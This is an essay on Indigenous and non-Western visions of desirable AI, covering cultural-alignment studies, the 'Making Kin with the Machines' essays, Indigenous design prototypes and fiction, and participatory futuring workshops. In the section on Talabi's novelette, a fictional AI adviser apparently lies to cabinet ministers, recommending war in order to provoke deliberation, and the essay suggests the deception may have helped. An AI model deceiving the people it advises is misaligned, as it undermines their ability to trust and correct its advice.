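# Non-Western and Indigenous visions of desirable AI, and their translation into technical design

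## What are these visions, and what does it mean to translate them into design?

In January 2025, more than forty Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander researchers, practitioners, community members and allies met at Macquarie University in Sydney to describe the AI they would like to see in ten years' time. Barrowcliffe, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) wrote up the result in *Envisioning Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander AI Futures Communique*, which Google Research also lists among its publications. The group wants AI systems to encode Indigenous protocols "as rules", and consent to the use of Indigenous data to lapse after a set time unless the people concerned renew it. To build such a system, an engineer would first need to know whose protocols apply and who has the standing to consent. Storing an expiry date with each recording is easy, but it is much less clear what to do on that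 date with a model that has already learned from the recording.

A vision here is a community's or an author's account of a future with AI that they would want. It may be a declaration, as in Sydney, or a story, an artwork or a prototype. Translation means turning a vision into something engineers can build or test. It usually involves writing a specification, a statement of what a system must do that is exact enough to check whether the system does it. Indigenous peoples have produced such visions, and so have writers, artists and scholars from African, Asian and Latin American traditions. Some of them think translation can succeed, some want it only under a community's authority, and some do not want it at all. The Sydney communiqué records that some of the people it represents distrust AI and would rather nobody used it.

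### Who counts as Indigenous, and how far "non-Western" stretches

There is no single international definition of Indigenous peoples. *Indigenous Peoples*, a guide from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, puts self-identification first, meaning that a person identifies with an Indigenous people and is accepted by that people as a member. Other criteria include the earliest continuous occupation of a territory, a language or institutions that the people has chosen to maintain, recognition by others as a distinct group, and past or continuing dispossession or discrimination. By these criteria, there are more than 476 million Indigenous people in over 90 countries, and more than 70 per cent of them live in Asia and the Pacific. The term covers adivasi, scheduled tribes, adat communities and some pastoralists, as well as First Nations. The United Nations, in *Honouring Indigenous Midwives*,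 puts the number of Indigenous cultures at 5,000. A single Indigenous view of AI is therefore unlikely, and Brown, Whaanga and Lewis (2023) say in *Relation-Oriented AI* that there isn't one.

Some governments reject the term "indigenous peoples". Global Issues' *Asia* (2017), drawing on the International Work Group for Indigenous Affairs, reported that the Chinese government does not recognise it, although China's constitution protects the rights of officially recognised ethnic minorities. Representatives of those minorities had not readily adopted the term either. Melbourne Asia Review's *Unveiling ‘colour-blind’ ideology* attributes the official reluctance to history, politics and race. The choice of term matters legally because, as FAO points out, the UN declaration on Indigenous rights is arguably more comprehensive than the international instruments on minorities.

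"Non-Western" is an even looser term. It covers both Alibaba and Te Hiku Media, a community-led Māori initiative in New Zealand. It includes peoples without a state as well as China, India and Japan, which have their own AI industries. China's is very large. Chinese companies produced 30 notable models in 2025, twice as many as the year before, while American companies produced 50, according to The Next Web (2026). In March 2026 the top American model led the top Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent, on the measure used in Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026).

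Building AI outside the West does not by itself produce a design drawn from local traditions. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares how ten Chinese models, ten American models and thousands of people in the two countries answered two standard surveys. One survey measures moral intuitions such as care, loyalty and respect for authority. The other asks how far actions such as divorce or corporal punishment can be justified. All twenty models answered both surveys more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the second survey, the Chinese models leaned slightly less toward American answers than the American models did, but this difference was about a tenth the size of the lean itself.

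*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six models built for Indian users with six global ones and found that the Indian models matched Indian values and everyday practices no better. The average American survey respondent came closer to Indian values than any of the Indian models.

The evidence is mixed. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) scored models on the cultural dimensions of the social psychologist Geert Hofstede and found that Alibaba's Qwen closely matched Chinese values, while DeepSeek looked more like the American models. The results therefore depend partly on which model is tested and how alignment is measured. None of these measures can show that a model was designed from Confucian or Daoist thought, even if it answered exactly like the average Chinese respondent. A national average also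 provides little information about the values of Tibetan or Uyghur respondents.

For the smaller peoples inside these countries, the gap starts with language. *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (Wang, Jo and Mimno, 2025) tested six Chinese and four Western open models on 21 language variants. The two groups were strong and weak in nearly the same languages (a correlation of 0.93), except that the Chinese models were better at Mandarin. They handled French and German well, but most of the models could not identify a text as Uyghur. Wang and colleagues suspect that the similarity comes from shared training data and shared, mostly English, benchmarks. Larger models have not closed the gap. *Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models in Tibetan, Mongolian and Uyghur, partly on history, folklore and traditional medicine. Google's Gemini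 3 Flash scored 67 out of 100 on this cultural knowledge in Tibetan, and the best Chinese model scored 40. Google's score may be inflated, because one Gemini model helped to write some of the questions and another helped to grade answers. But Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which graded answers but wrote no questions, also beat every Chinese model on cultural knowledge in all three languages.

### Words that the visions rely on

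An epistemology is an account of what counts as knowledge and how people come to have it. The makers of Hua Ki'i, a prototype app that recognises objects and names them in Hawaiian, relied on community protocols to check whether a translation was appropriate. They could instead have counted how often a word appears in online text, which would have rested on a different epistemology.

An ontology is an account of what kinds of things exist. In many Indigenous ontologies, animals, wind, rock and ocean are kin. Brown and colleagues therefore take seriously the question of whether an AI system could also be kin, and what its status would be, and they leave the answer to each community.

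Relationality is the view that relationships, and the duties they carry, make persons, land and things what they are. The Aboriginal English word Country expresses a similar idea, referring to land, water, sky, beings and ancestors as one living whole to which people have duties. On a relational view, an AI system begins in the mine that supplied its metal rather than with its code. In their guidelines, Brown and colleagues ask designers to take responsibility for the hardware from the extraction of its materials to their return to the earth.

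Coloniality is the pattern of power that colonial rule set up and that outlasts it, in which outsiders take what a people has and decide what it is worth. Rose Barrowcliffe, a Butchulla person and the communiqué's lead author, gave an example in *Report calls for AI road map* (Ham, 2025). If someone asks an image generator for an "Aboriginal art work", it returns a blend of styles from across the internet. Each style belongs to particular artists, who use it to record the stories and knowledge of their own Country. The blend erases the differences between these styles, and the communities get nothing back.

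A protocol, in Indigenous usage, is a set of agreed rules for entering and keeping relationships with people, places and knowledge. The Lakota artist Suzanne Kite, for example, used the protocol for building a sweat lodge as a guide to building computer hardware in a good way. Brown and colleagues quote Angelina Hurley, whose guide to working with Indigenous people in Western Sydney suggests thinking of protocols as a code of manners more than as rules to obey. But the Sydney group wants machines to hold them as rules. Manners vary with the occasion, so a programmer would have to decide how much of that flexibility to keep.

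Indigenous data sovereignty is the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data about their people, lands and knowledge, wherever it is held. SBS, an Australian public broadcaster, reported on a workshop where Aboriginal organisations, including the data unit of the Anindilyakwa Land Council, argued for this right. They wanted Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people to be at the centre of decisions about how others gather and interpret data on their communities. The national statistics bureau later joined the discussions.

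Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) is the standard by which a people exercises such a right when somebody proposes a project. FAO explains each word. "Free" means without pressure and on the community's own timetable. "Prior" means well before anyone authorises or starts the work. "Informed" covers what the people must learn before and during the consent process. "Consent" is a collective decision that the people reach in their customary way and can withdraw at any stage. They can also decline to begin the process, and then no further contact should follow. Refusal, a community's decision to keep some knowledge, role or place closed to AI, therefore already has a basis in international practice.

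### How a language model is made

A language model starts as a very large set of numbers with no useful content. Developers gather text, called training data, and a program adjusts the numbers until the model becomes good at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Alibaba used 18 trillion tokens of text for Qwen2.5. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples or rewards to change how it behaves. A reward is a score given to the model's output, and the training teaches the model to raise that score. Often people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns from their choices to produce the score. Some developers also write a constitution, a list of principles that a model uses to judge and correct answers during training. After release, users can steer the model with written instructions, such as a persona to adopt, which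 leave its numbers unchanged. Values can enter at any of these stages, through the choice of texts or examples, the people who compare answers, the wording of the constitution or the user's instructions.

Haslett and colleagues suggest three ways American values might have entered Chinese models, though they call this speculation because companies keep their training data secret. About half the text on the web is in English. Some developers may have trained their models on the output of American ones. Fine-tuning also commonly rewards a model for being harmless, which is close to "care", the dimension of the moral survey that American respondents rated highest and Chinese respondents rated only as average. On this account, Chinese models could have come to favour American values without any of their developers deciding that they should.

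### Whether design should draw on particular traditions at all

The argument for translating these visions into design starts from the claim that no design is culturally neutral. Harrell and Olson's *Cultural Computing/Indigenous Values* puts it as "all technical systems are cultural systems". They wrote it after attending a workshop in Hawai'i in March 2019, one of two held by the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group, whose explorations later led to a research programme called Abundant Intelligences. People make technologies in a particular time and place, with shared assumptions they seldom state. Computers in turn shape culture, because people use them to build shared knowledge and beliefs. AI was also shaped by its circumstances. Military and industrial uses drove much of the early research, and a change of funding policy at the US defence research agency DARPA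 set back general AI research in the 1970s.

Harrell and Olson argue that a system designed without consulting any tradition still reflects the tradition of its makers. They want developers to make these hidden values explicit, and they propose "cultural computing", research that seeks technical innovation by starting from values and activities that computing commonly leaves out.

Values can enter a system unnoticed, but this premise doesn't establish the conclusion that anyone can deliberately build in a chosen value and keep it intact. The Chinese case supports the premise, since data and training methods do seem to have brought American values into Chinese models. It also gives some reason to doubt the conclusion. Chinese regulations have required AI services to uphold socialist values since 2023, and the models still answered like Americans, though neither survey tests for socialist values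 specifically.

The rival proposal is to build AI on principles that everybody can share and let individuals adjust the rest. Governments, companies and other bodies have published many declarations of such principles. According to Brown and colleagues' summary, these usually cover fairness, intelligibility, privacy, and limits on AI's power to hurt or deceive people. Engineers can build to one such list, and auditors can check it anywhere. The proposal also avoids treating people as if they were all typical of their culture. On the moral survey, the average Chinese answers resembled individual Americans' answers slightly more than those of individual Chinese respondents, so a designer who tuned a model to "Chinese values" would misjudge many Chinese users. Indigenous authors don't reject shared principles either. The Sydney communiqué calls for AI policies to embed the UN declaration on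 Indigenous rights, and argues that all Australians would benefit because Indigenous rights are human rights.

Brown and colleagues object that Indigenous people had little voice in writing the declarations, which rarely take up their rights. Barrowcliffe objects that technologists in San Francisco or Sydney decide what would be good for communities, when communities should say what they want fixed. Individual settings also raise a problem of consent, because free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) belongs to a people collectively, and a user's settings take effect only after developers have collected the data. A defender of shared principles could reply that consent is a matter for law and contracts, and that the model's design can stay general.

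How much settings can do is partly an empirical question, and the results so far are poor. Haslett and colleagues tried asking questions in Chinese and using a Chinese persona. On the second survey, matching the language or the persona to a nationality each raised a model's similarity to those respondents by about 0.04, while the gap between the two nationalities was 0.30. Agarwal and colleagues got negligible gains from several kinds of prompt. But the personas in Haslett and colleagues' study were a single sentence naming a country, the models date from 2025 or earlier, and both studies scored the results against national averages. Neither tested whether a model can follow one person's own detailed account of what they value, which is what a defender of individual settings has in mind.

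## How have artists and writers described the AI they want?

Fiction and art can describe values in the detail that surveys and lists of principles leave out. To illustrate the principle that AI should respect elders, a storyteller has to decide what the machine does when it meets an elder, who benefits and who is annoyed. The resulting story often describes what happens more exactly than the principle does, but gives less exact guidance on what to build.

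### Indigenous futurism and Africanfuturism

Indigenous futurism is the scholar Grace Dillon's term for science fiction and art in which Indigenous people draw on their own traditions to imagine the future. It counters the assumption that Indigenous peoples belong to the past and that advanced technology is not theirs.

Africanfuturism has a more contested history. The critic Mark Dery introduced the term Afrofuturism in 1993 for speculative fiction about African American themes and concerns. The introduction to Brittle Paper's anthology of African stories, *Africanfuturism* (2020), traces what followed. In 2018 the writer Mohale Mashigo argued that Africans living in Africa needed "something entirely different" and invited others to name it. The next year, the Nigerian-American novelist Nnedi Okorafor published a definition of Africanfuturism. She describes Black people in Africa and the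 diaspora as connected by blood, spirit, history and future, but roots the genre in Africa first and does not centre it on the West. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *Afrofuturism, Africanfuturism, and the Language of Black Speculative Literature* includes her example of the difference. In an Afrofuturist story, Wakanda, the fictional African kingdom of the *Black Panther* films, would open its first foreign outpost in Oakland, California, whereas in an Africanfuturist story it would choose a neighbouring African country.

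Okorafor also expects the genre to be mostly optimistic and to focus more on "what is and can/will be" than on what could have been (quoted in UW-Milwaukee's *Slow Digest*). Her story "Mother of Invention" (2018) is set in a technologically advanced Nigeria. In *Afro versus African Futurism in Nnedi Okorafor's "The Magical Negro"*, Väätänen (2019) interprets this choice as cutting ties with the Anglo-American setting. The heroine's neighbours call women who have children with married men home-wreckers, and only her smart home speaks to her.

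*Slate* published the story with a response by the technology journalist Stacey Higginbotham, which a MetaFilter post, *The Mother of Invention*, quotes. Higginbotham contrasts today's smart homes, which are clusters of gadgets that people program, with the one in the story, which anticipates what its owner needs and acts unasked. That could go well or horribly wrong. An expert picking out a feature in this way is the simplest form of translation from story to design. But the house's companionship matters so much to its owner because the neighbours withhold theirs, and a maker of smart homes can do little about that.

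### Can a machine be kin?

The best-known Indigenous argument about AI came out of an essay contest. Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, had written a manifesto against treating the world as something computers could fully know and simulate. He proposed "extended intelligence" and approved of design guidelines centred on human well-being. In *Making Kin with the Machines*, Lewis, Arista and colleagues (2018) replied that Ito's approach still put humans at the centre. They proposed extending the circle of relationships to machines, arguing that Indigenous epistemologies are much better at respectfully accommodating the non-human. Noelani Arista, Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite each wrote a section from one tradition, and Lewis and his co-authors all stressed that they did not speak for their peoples.

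Arista, a Hawaiian historian, starts from the story of Hāloa, a stillborn child whose parents were the sky father and the maker of the stars. Hāloa's buried body grew into kalo (taro), the main food of Hawaiians. A second child received the same name, and the elder brother has fed the people ever since. Arista respells AI as ʻĀIna, a pun on ʻāina (land), and suggests treating it like everything else that nourishes people. People would then have a duty to keep their relationship with AI pono, meaning correct, balanced and beneficial. Arista argues that people now imagine AI as a tool or slave that adds to the wealth and mana (power, prestige) of its developers, and that this relationship is one-sided. Correcting it would mean judging an AI system by the health of land and people together, over several generations.

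Arista warns against reducing pono to a single measure, which is difficult for engineers because a training reward is a single measure. Arista's own attempt to explain aloha to people shows how much context such a concept needs. For a two-year project, Arista posted one word a day on Facebook to get people beyond the tourist industry's definition, "love, hello and goodbye". Definitions alone were not enough, so Arista added songs, chants and hula, and asked readers to correct any mistakes.

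Pechawis writes as a Plains Cree person. The Cree language divides things into animate and inanimate, but some things can change category. Some toys, for example, are animate only while a child plays with them. A record player is animate, but a radio is not. Both animate and inanimate things have a place in the circle of kinship. Pechawis asked Keith Goulet, a Cree language keeper, whether AI could join that circle, and Goulet answered in terms of grammar, saying that a younger AI would be *nisîmis*, my younger brother or sister. Goulet himself would accept an AI as kin, but he would not treat all kin alike, just as he would not treat a baby giraffe as he treats his baby grandchild. He also thought many Cree people would refuse to accept AI at all.

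For Pechawis, accepting AI as kin would mean bringing it into Cree cultural life, first by teaching it the language and perhaps later by inviting it to ceremonies. This is partly for protection, because Pechawis is less afraid of a rogue machine than of powerful, anonymous ones that serve governments and companies and act on the values behind past genocides. Indigenous people could build their own AI, using programming languages grounded in Cree thought. But they make up about 5 per cent of Canada's population and 2 per cent of that of the United States, so they would build only a tiny fraction of the world's AI. Pechawis therefore proposes befriending machines that other people have made. This depends on a future AI that is curious about humans and free to act on what it learns from them, and Pechawis acknowledges borrowing from science fiction.

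Kite does not make a relationship with a machine depend on how clever it is. In Lakota thought, stones are ancestors that speak, know things and want to help. Spirits come from an outside power called Tákuškaŋškaŋ, and people can draw them out but never create them. An engineer therefore could not give a machine a spirit, though its materials might already hold one. Kite bases the duties of a relationship with AI on the *huŋká*, a ceremony for making human relatives, in which the person seeking the bond gives away possessions and provides a feast. The relationship extends to the stones used to make the AI and the mines they came from, so a designer might have to start by changing suppliers.

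### The objection from extraction

In early 2018 Pechawis and his wife gave a dinner for mostly Native friends from several nations and raised the idea of AI as kin. Most of the guests opposed it, some vehemently. One wrote afterwards that companies had already advanced AI as "exploitative, capitalist technology", and that this did not bode well. If kinship depends on reciprocity, a technology made by taking without giving back does not become kin by being called kin, and the name might even make the taking look respectable.

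Pechawis accepts that the fears are well grounded. But he replies that in Cree understanding these machines are our kin, and that the task is to imagine relationships based on love instead of fear. His reply mostly restates what the guests doubted, and Goulet's expectation that many Cree would refuse counts against it.

Kite's section contains a better answer, although Kite does not address the dinner guests. If the stones are already relatives, careless mining wrongs them whether or not anyone makes a computer from the metal. Extraction is then a reason to change how people build machines rather than to deny that machines are kin. But this does not settle how to treat the many machines that already contain badly mined metal, or whether a community should use them in the meantime. The four authors say they do not know whether frameworks like theirs can be extended into guidelines for everyone,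 and they expect the path from such concepts to software specifications to be long.

### From an essay to a position paper

The essay was one starting point for the two Hawaiʻi workshops of 2019. Another was a 2017 paper on Aboriginal knowledge and robotics, co-written by Angie Abdilla, founder of the consultancy Old Ways, New. When the Canadian research institute CIFAR invited proposals for workshops on AI and society, Abdilla organised the first meeting with Jason Edward Lewis and the Hawaiian researcher ʻŌiwi Parker Jones. According to *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (Lewis, 2020), the meeting was held in Hawaiʻi because several of the founders had ties there, because it was about halfway between the participants from north and south, and because the colonial view that Indigenous people cannot contribute to modern technology was weaker there than elsewhere.

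Thirty-five people accepted invitations to the first workshop, on 1 and 2 March, most of them Indigenous people from Aotearoa (New Zealand), Australia, North America and the Pacific. Michelle Lee Brown, a Basque scholar, asked small groups to imagine a gathering of their own community in 50 to 100 years, and an object or being through which the community interacted with AI. The groups had to say what this object or being was made of and how it connected to their past. In the wider discussions, Māori participants speculated about holographic aunties who would help pass knowledge down to grandchildren. Anishinaabe participants described the *oskabewis*, a respected, unobtrusive helper at ceremonies, as a model for AI. The helper became one of the workshop's five themes, as a middle way between seeing machines as slaves and seeing them as tyrants. Invited artists drew the conversation as it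 happened, and the participants then used the drawings as shared reference points.

The group repeatedly raised the danger that outsiders would misuse what it shared. It kept the audio recordings for internal use, and the participants agreed to review the text before publication so that they could keep some knowledge among themselves. The published visions are therefore the ones their makers were willing to release.

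Thirteen people returned for a residency in two Honolulu houses from 26 May to 2 June. One team built Hua Kiʻi, the app that names objects in Hawaiian, and others wrote essays or imagined futures. The resulting position paper is dated 30 January 2020, and CIFAR announced it that July (Davidson, 2020). The paper is about 200 pages long and illustrated throughout. Its fourteen contributions include design guidelines, scholarly essays, stories, poems and accounts of prototypes.

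The mixture was deliberate, because the group did not want a unified voice and thought an "unruly" format suited a conversation that had barely begun. It had also recruited many artists, since art is often a primary way of communicating knowledge in Indigenous communities. But a busy developer could read only the three pages of guidelines, which come closest to a summary, and miss how much the imagined machines differ from one another.

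### Machines that give, lend and refuse

The Anishinaabe artist Scott Benesiinaabandan imagined the Octopus Bag Device, a computer held between the back teeth and the cheek. It would use the wearer's DNA to store data and compute, and would communicate partly through smell and vibrations in the jaw. Because each person's DNA differs, each device would work differently, which Benesiinaabandan expects would give people more security and sovereignty than one operating system for everyone. Computing with DNA would also remove the need to take resources from the land.

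These technical notes interrupt a story about a boy whose village is dying of an unknown sickness. An old woman with sharp teeth owns the device that will cure it. The boy has three chances to pin her to the ground, and if he fails she will eat him. The first time, he relies on strength and a frog's medicine, and fails. The second time, he tries to sneak up on her and lands in wolf dung. Before the last fight, he drops his knife, arrows and moccasins, all gifts from a family he can barely remember. He collapses as he reaches her. He wakes up wearing the bag with the device inside, and the story ends before he uses it.

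An engineer could take one requirement from the notes, that a person's data stay on that person's body. In the story, the device cannot be won by force or cunning and comes as a gift to someone who has given up everything else for his people. That condition of access would be much harder to specify. The design also leaves a problem of consent, because relatives share DNA, which Benesiinaabandan describes as an archive of memories and stories reaching back through the generations. One wearer who opened the archive might expose the whole family.

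Ashley Cordes, a citizen of the Coquille Nation in Oregon, stays closer to existing technology. Cordes proposes a tribal digital currency that combines AI with a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that is hard to alter. A percentage of each purchase would go to a community fund. AI would help set the percentage and choose what the fund supports, and the blockchain would record each decision so people could trace it later. The system would be accountable to the nation instead of a bank, and the coins could be made unusable outside the reservation, which would keep money with local businesses.

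Cordes grounds this in Coquille ideas of trust and care, which the nation defines through actions such as looking after old people and practising potlatch, a tradition of giving that also serves as a banking system. Cordes extends this care to AI and, with the illustrator Kari Noe, designed a necklace of dentalium shells, a traditional currency, as a gift for it. Cordes also asks developers to give AI a good "data diet", which for a lending system would mean leaving out a borrower's race or weight.

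Much of this could become a specification, and Cordes acknowledges the risks, including volatile prices, legal hurdles and heavy electricity use. Cordes's suggestion that AI could award loans based on family lineage or volunteer hours, instead of ordinary credit history, would need more argument. Lineage could disadvantage people who grew up cut off from their families, and counting volunteer hours would disadvantage those too ill to volunteer. A record that resists alteration is also poorly suited to consent that a people can withdraw, because the nation could add the withdrawal as a new entry but the old entries would remain.

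Brown describes an AI that often declines to help. *Txitxardin* is an old Basque name for young eels. Sellers replaced it with "angula" because they thought it was too hard to pronounce for marketing. In Brown's planned virtual reality experience, the player enters dark water and may meet an Eel Elder. The AI checks the moon phase, the season, and the player's region and direction of movement, then picks at random from the teachings that suit that combination. At the wrong time, the eel may stay away, or it may swim around a player who sings to it but teach nothing. If an experienced player tries to force a lesson, the eel shakes its head, clicks goodbye and leaves. Players who quit without the proper ending may have to rebuild the relationship before the eel will teach them again. The eel speaks only Basque, so players must remember its words and look up their meaning elsewhere.

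Of the creative pieces, Brown's design is the closest to something testable. A tester could set the wrong moon phase and check that the eel refuses. Most of it could be built with a calendar, a table of teachings and a random number, without machine learning. It also shows how the Sydney group's 2025 wish for machines that hold protocols as rules might work in practice. But Brown also wants the AI to learn nuances and judge when a player may properly leave, and there the protocol is again a matter of manners rather than rules. Commercial designers generally try to remove waiting and refusal from their products, but in Brown's design a refusal is part of the teaching because it sends the player to find out why this was the wrong time.

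Refusal is much less gentle in "Dreams of Kuanoʻo", a comic story by the Northern Cheyenne engineer Michael Running Wolf. In the story, Hawaiʻi is independent again, and every visitor must use an AI guide called Kuanoʻo. A retired American who once served there as a soldier arrives on holiday and learns that he must pay for every five seconds of English he speaks in public, unless he joins the ten-hour queue for a free speech zone. Kuanoʻo looks up his driving record and credit history, doubles his fee because of his low friendliness score, and warns that he will be deported if the score drops below 3.3. When he is rude, she apologises to the other passengers for him and waits for him to thank her.

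The comedy comes from a reversal in which an American has to learn the local history, respect the local language and submit to another state's files on him. Yet Running Wolf follows the story with a practical account of the speech and image data that such a guide would need, and says that Kuanoʻo is "within reach". Readers can enjoy the scoring system as a joke, a warning, revenge or all three, but an engineer would have to decide whether to include it in the specification.

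Lewis's own contribution, "Quartet", pairs poems, some made largely of dots and coordinates, with a short explanation. In it, a Hawaiian child grows up with three AIs. One starts from Hawaiian ideas of land, responsibility and family, another is based on the Blackfoot language, in which everything is in flux, and a third, modelled on the octopus, translates between them. None commands the others. They discuss what is happening and make suggestions to the child. Lewis claims that several different minds, each with its own history, will serve a community better than one general system.

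### An AI made of ancestors

*A Dream of Electric Mothers* (2023), a novelette by the Nigerian engineer and writer Wole Talabi, is set in a Yoruba republic that scans its citizens' minds before they die. Millions of these scans are merged into a single mind, an adviser that speaks in a chorus of women's voices. Cabinet ministers consult it in their sleep. Each asks the same question separately, and technicians compare the answers as a check.

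The republic has a border dispute with the neighbouring kingdom of Dahomey. The information minister, Jibola, wants the cabinet to argue it out and says that a little acrimony may be necessary when lives are at stake. The others outvote him. The electric mother recommends immediate invasion, because this gives the best chance of keeping the republic's "life quality index" above 83 per cent for the next thousand years. Dolapo, the defence minister, objects that war would violate the will of the people in the territory and kill many people. The machine agrees but does not change its advice.

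Dolapo also privately wants to speak to her dead mother. An ancestor inside the machine warns her that it holds only memories, knowledge and a record of emotions, not her mother's *ori*, or essence. This is close to Kite's view that people cannot make spirits, though here the copy still comforts Dolapo. She learns that a neighbour's dog had bitten her mother, but her mother told Dolapo it would not bite so that she would not grow up afraid. Back in the cabinet room, Dolapo concludes that the call for war was a similar lie, meant to push the ministers into thinking for themselves. She proposes that they put the advice on hold and resume deliberating, and the vote is unanimous.

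Talabi attaches no design proposal to the story, and a system modelled on it would be unusual, since AI principles usually limit deception and here a deception may have prevented a war. But Dolapo cannot check her interpretation. She wonders whether she really met her mother or whether the machine showed her whatever would move her. If she has misread the machine, the ministers ignored sincere advice, though that may still have been the right thing to do. The story also bears on Cordes's suggestion that AI could take over lending decisions that community members find ethically hard. Talabi's ministers are tempted to hand over a hard decision for much the same reason, but they end up taking it back.

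A smaller detail, the ceremony before a consultation, would be easier to turn into a requirement. It normally takes half a day and is led by an Ifá priest who also runs diagnostics on the machine. Its official purpose is to let the public know when ministers are using the shared mind. Dolapo persuades the cabinet to skip it because the matter is urgent, then uses the session to look for her mother. The technician's report afterwards shows nothing unusual. The ceremony might not have stopped her, but the public would have known the ministers were consulting the machine.

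## How is a community helped to state the future it wants?

Unlike a novelist, a village or a network of young people has to work out a future in conversation, and somebody usually has to start that conversation. Michelle Lee Brown started it at the first Hawaiʻi workshop, where the participants had accepted an invitation to talk about AI and many were artists. People who have never used the technology tend to need more help from the researchers, which makes it harder to tell whether the future they describe is their own or the researchers'.

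### Prompts, toolkits and circles

Speculative design means making objects or scenes from possible futures to discuss which futures people want. The designers Anthony Dunne and Fiona Raby popularized it. A speculative design workshop usually begins with a prompt that sets aside some present-day constraints. Participants add to it by talking, drawing, writing or building, then discuss what they would want to keep. The researchers record the workshop and look for recurring values.

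The prompt can be very short. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (2026) describes two workshops in which members of the public completed a story about waking up to find that something extraordinary, or in another version something awful, had happened with their AI agent. The choice of adjective probably decides whether the researchers hear about hopes or fears.

Some workshops go on to ask how to bring about the desired future. In *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026), leaders from several sectors described desirable futures and then turned them into actions and research priorities. Disagreements emerged as they moved from aspirations to actions, for example over whether openness was an end in itself or a means to something else, and whether it should be mandatory. A workshop that stops once everyone endorses a vision may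 never uncover such disagreements.

Other researchers have tried to change where the prompts come from. Christina Harrington and Tawanna Dillahunt objected that popular scenarios of future technology centre on the needs of affluent white people in wealthy countries (quoted in Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025, *Scenarios in Computing Research*). In 2021 they worked remotely with young Black adults, who co-designed futures they had imagined themselves. The following year, Kirsten Bray, Harrington and colleagues published a speculative design toolkit that draws on Afrofuturism and is intended for community-led projects. Bray and Harrington had earlier recommended such material as easy for both designers and non-designers to use. A community can run its own session with a toolkit, but the people who wrote the toolkit have still chosen the starting point.

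Yarning is an Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander practice of conversation in which people share knowledge through stories, and listening matters as much as speaking. People sit in a circle, establish who they are and how they are connected, and come to the subject at their own pace. A researcher who uses the method tells stories too, instead of working through a list of questions. This gives the researcher less control over the topic, and the stories are harder to sort into requirements. Terry, Castro and colleagues point to African traditions that also guide people towards better futures, including oral storytelling and the work of griots, who keep and perform a community's history. Conventional methods for imagining the future seldom use these traditions.

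A group can also discuss a place's future while walking through it. The participants follow a familiar path and stop where something has changed or could change. The hope is that people will think of more when they see a dry well or an abandoned field than they would in a meeting room.

### The futures cone

Designers often explain what they are doing with a diagram called the futures cone, which the futurist Joseph Voros described in 2003. The present is at the tip, and the cone widens with time because more can happen in fifty years than in five. The whole cone contains the possible futures, a narrower cone inside it contains the probable ones, and another contains the preferable ones, which may not be probable. Suppose children herd the goats in a village where drones are getting cheaper. Herding by drone might be the probable future and herding by children the preferable one. In a workshop,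 the villagers could identify this difference and discuss what would make the preferable future more likely.

In *Speculative Design in Spiraling Time*, Eschrich, McMullen and Sterman (2025) object to the idea behind the cone diagram that time is a single line, running from a settled past into an open future that people can shape. Following Martijn Konings, they trace this experience of time to the rise of modern capitalism. Designers who think with the cone value a design by how possible and desirable its future is. Eschrich and colleagues argue that capitalism sustains itself by valuing speculations in the same way, and they doubt that this method suits Indigenous research.

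The cone's link with capitalism is not enough to disqualify it. Farmers surely compared likely harvests with the ones they hoped for long before stock markets existed, and a community that wants to influence engineers has to say what it prefers. A more serious problem is that the cone has no place for ancestors or descendants as people the living might consult.

### Two villages in Namibia

*Ancestral and Cultural Futuring* (Muashekele, Winschiers-Theophilus and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial of speculative design with two ovaHimba communities in north-western Namibia. The ovaHimba are semi-nomadic herders of cattle and goats who speak Otjiherero and honour their ancestors at a holy fire. The study was part of a green energy project in nine African countries, so it covered energy and new technology in general, including drones and robots, rather than AI alone. In February 2025, a member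 of the researchers' university, the Namibia University of Science and Technology, spoke in Paris about designing AI systems with ovaHimba and San communities.

Community members had already said what they needed energy for, including lighting, gardening and charging devices. The researchers considered these answers obvious and hoped speculation would bring out desires beyond daily needs.

The team already had ties to the communities. One member was a village elder who had been on the team since 2011, and the facilitator was a Himba computer science graduate with relatives in both communities. Over three days the team held four sessions, three in the village of Otjisa and one in Epupa, and asked permission to record at the start of each.

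Otjisa has no electricity and no mobile network, so remote co-design would have been impossible there. Fourteen people, eight men and six women, met under a tree for the first session. The researchers asked what the future was, and the first difficulty was translating the word. The group used *kombunda*, which means either something at the back or something a person wants to do later. One elder said the future was behind him. The participants explained that people can see what is in front of them, whereas the future is "something behind that is coming". When the researchers asked about its timescale, the participants spoke of seasons, especially the rainy season, rather than a number of years.

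Community members' own plans were about livestock and crops, and when they discussed these plans, they soon turned to obstacles such as the lack of rain. They ask their ancestors for rain and other blessings at the holy fire, and hold a larger ceremony there each year around June or July. Whenever they kill a goat or a cow, they read its intestines for signs of what is coming. They wait for it to happen rather than try to prevent it, and go to the holy fire to understand and accept it. Speculative designers, by contrast, ask people to choose among futures, which assumes that people can choose their future.

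Three elders led the second session, an hour-long walk. One participant remembered big trees, wildlife, hunting and honey, and proposed a future centred on wildlife and honey production. The researchers encouraged the group to extend the idea, but nobody did, so the researchers asked for ideas involving technology. The participants suggested a lodge for tourists, like those they had seen in other villages. The researchers noted the suggestion and explained that they were looking for ideas about green energy and emerging technologies.

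At the village's nearly dry well, the researchers began to suggest ideas themselves. They proposed a drought-resistant tree that ran on renewable energy, then artificial clouds, then a drone that would hunt and look after livestock. The clouds interested people most. One man asked how far the rain would reach, and the researchers said it could cover his field and the village. Others pointed at the sky and acted out making rain. But the participants kept asking whether any of this was possible. One said of the drone, "bring that robot first then I see". He also asked why the team had not continued with its usual discussions about designing technology together.

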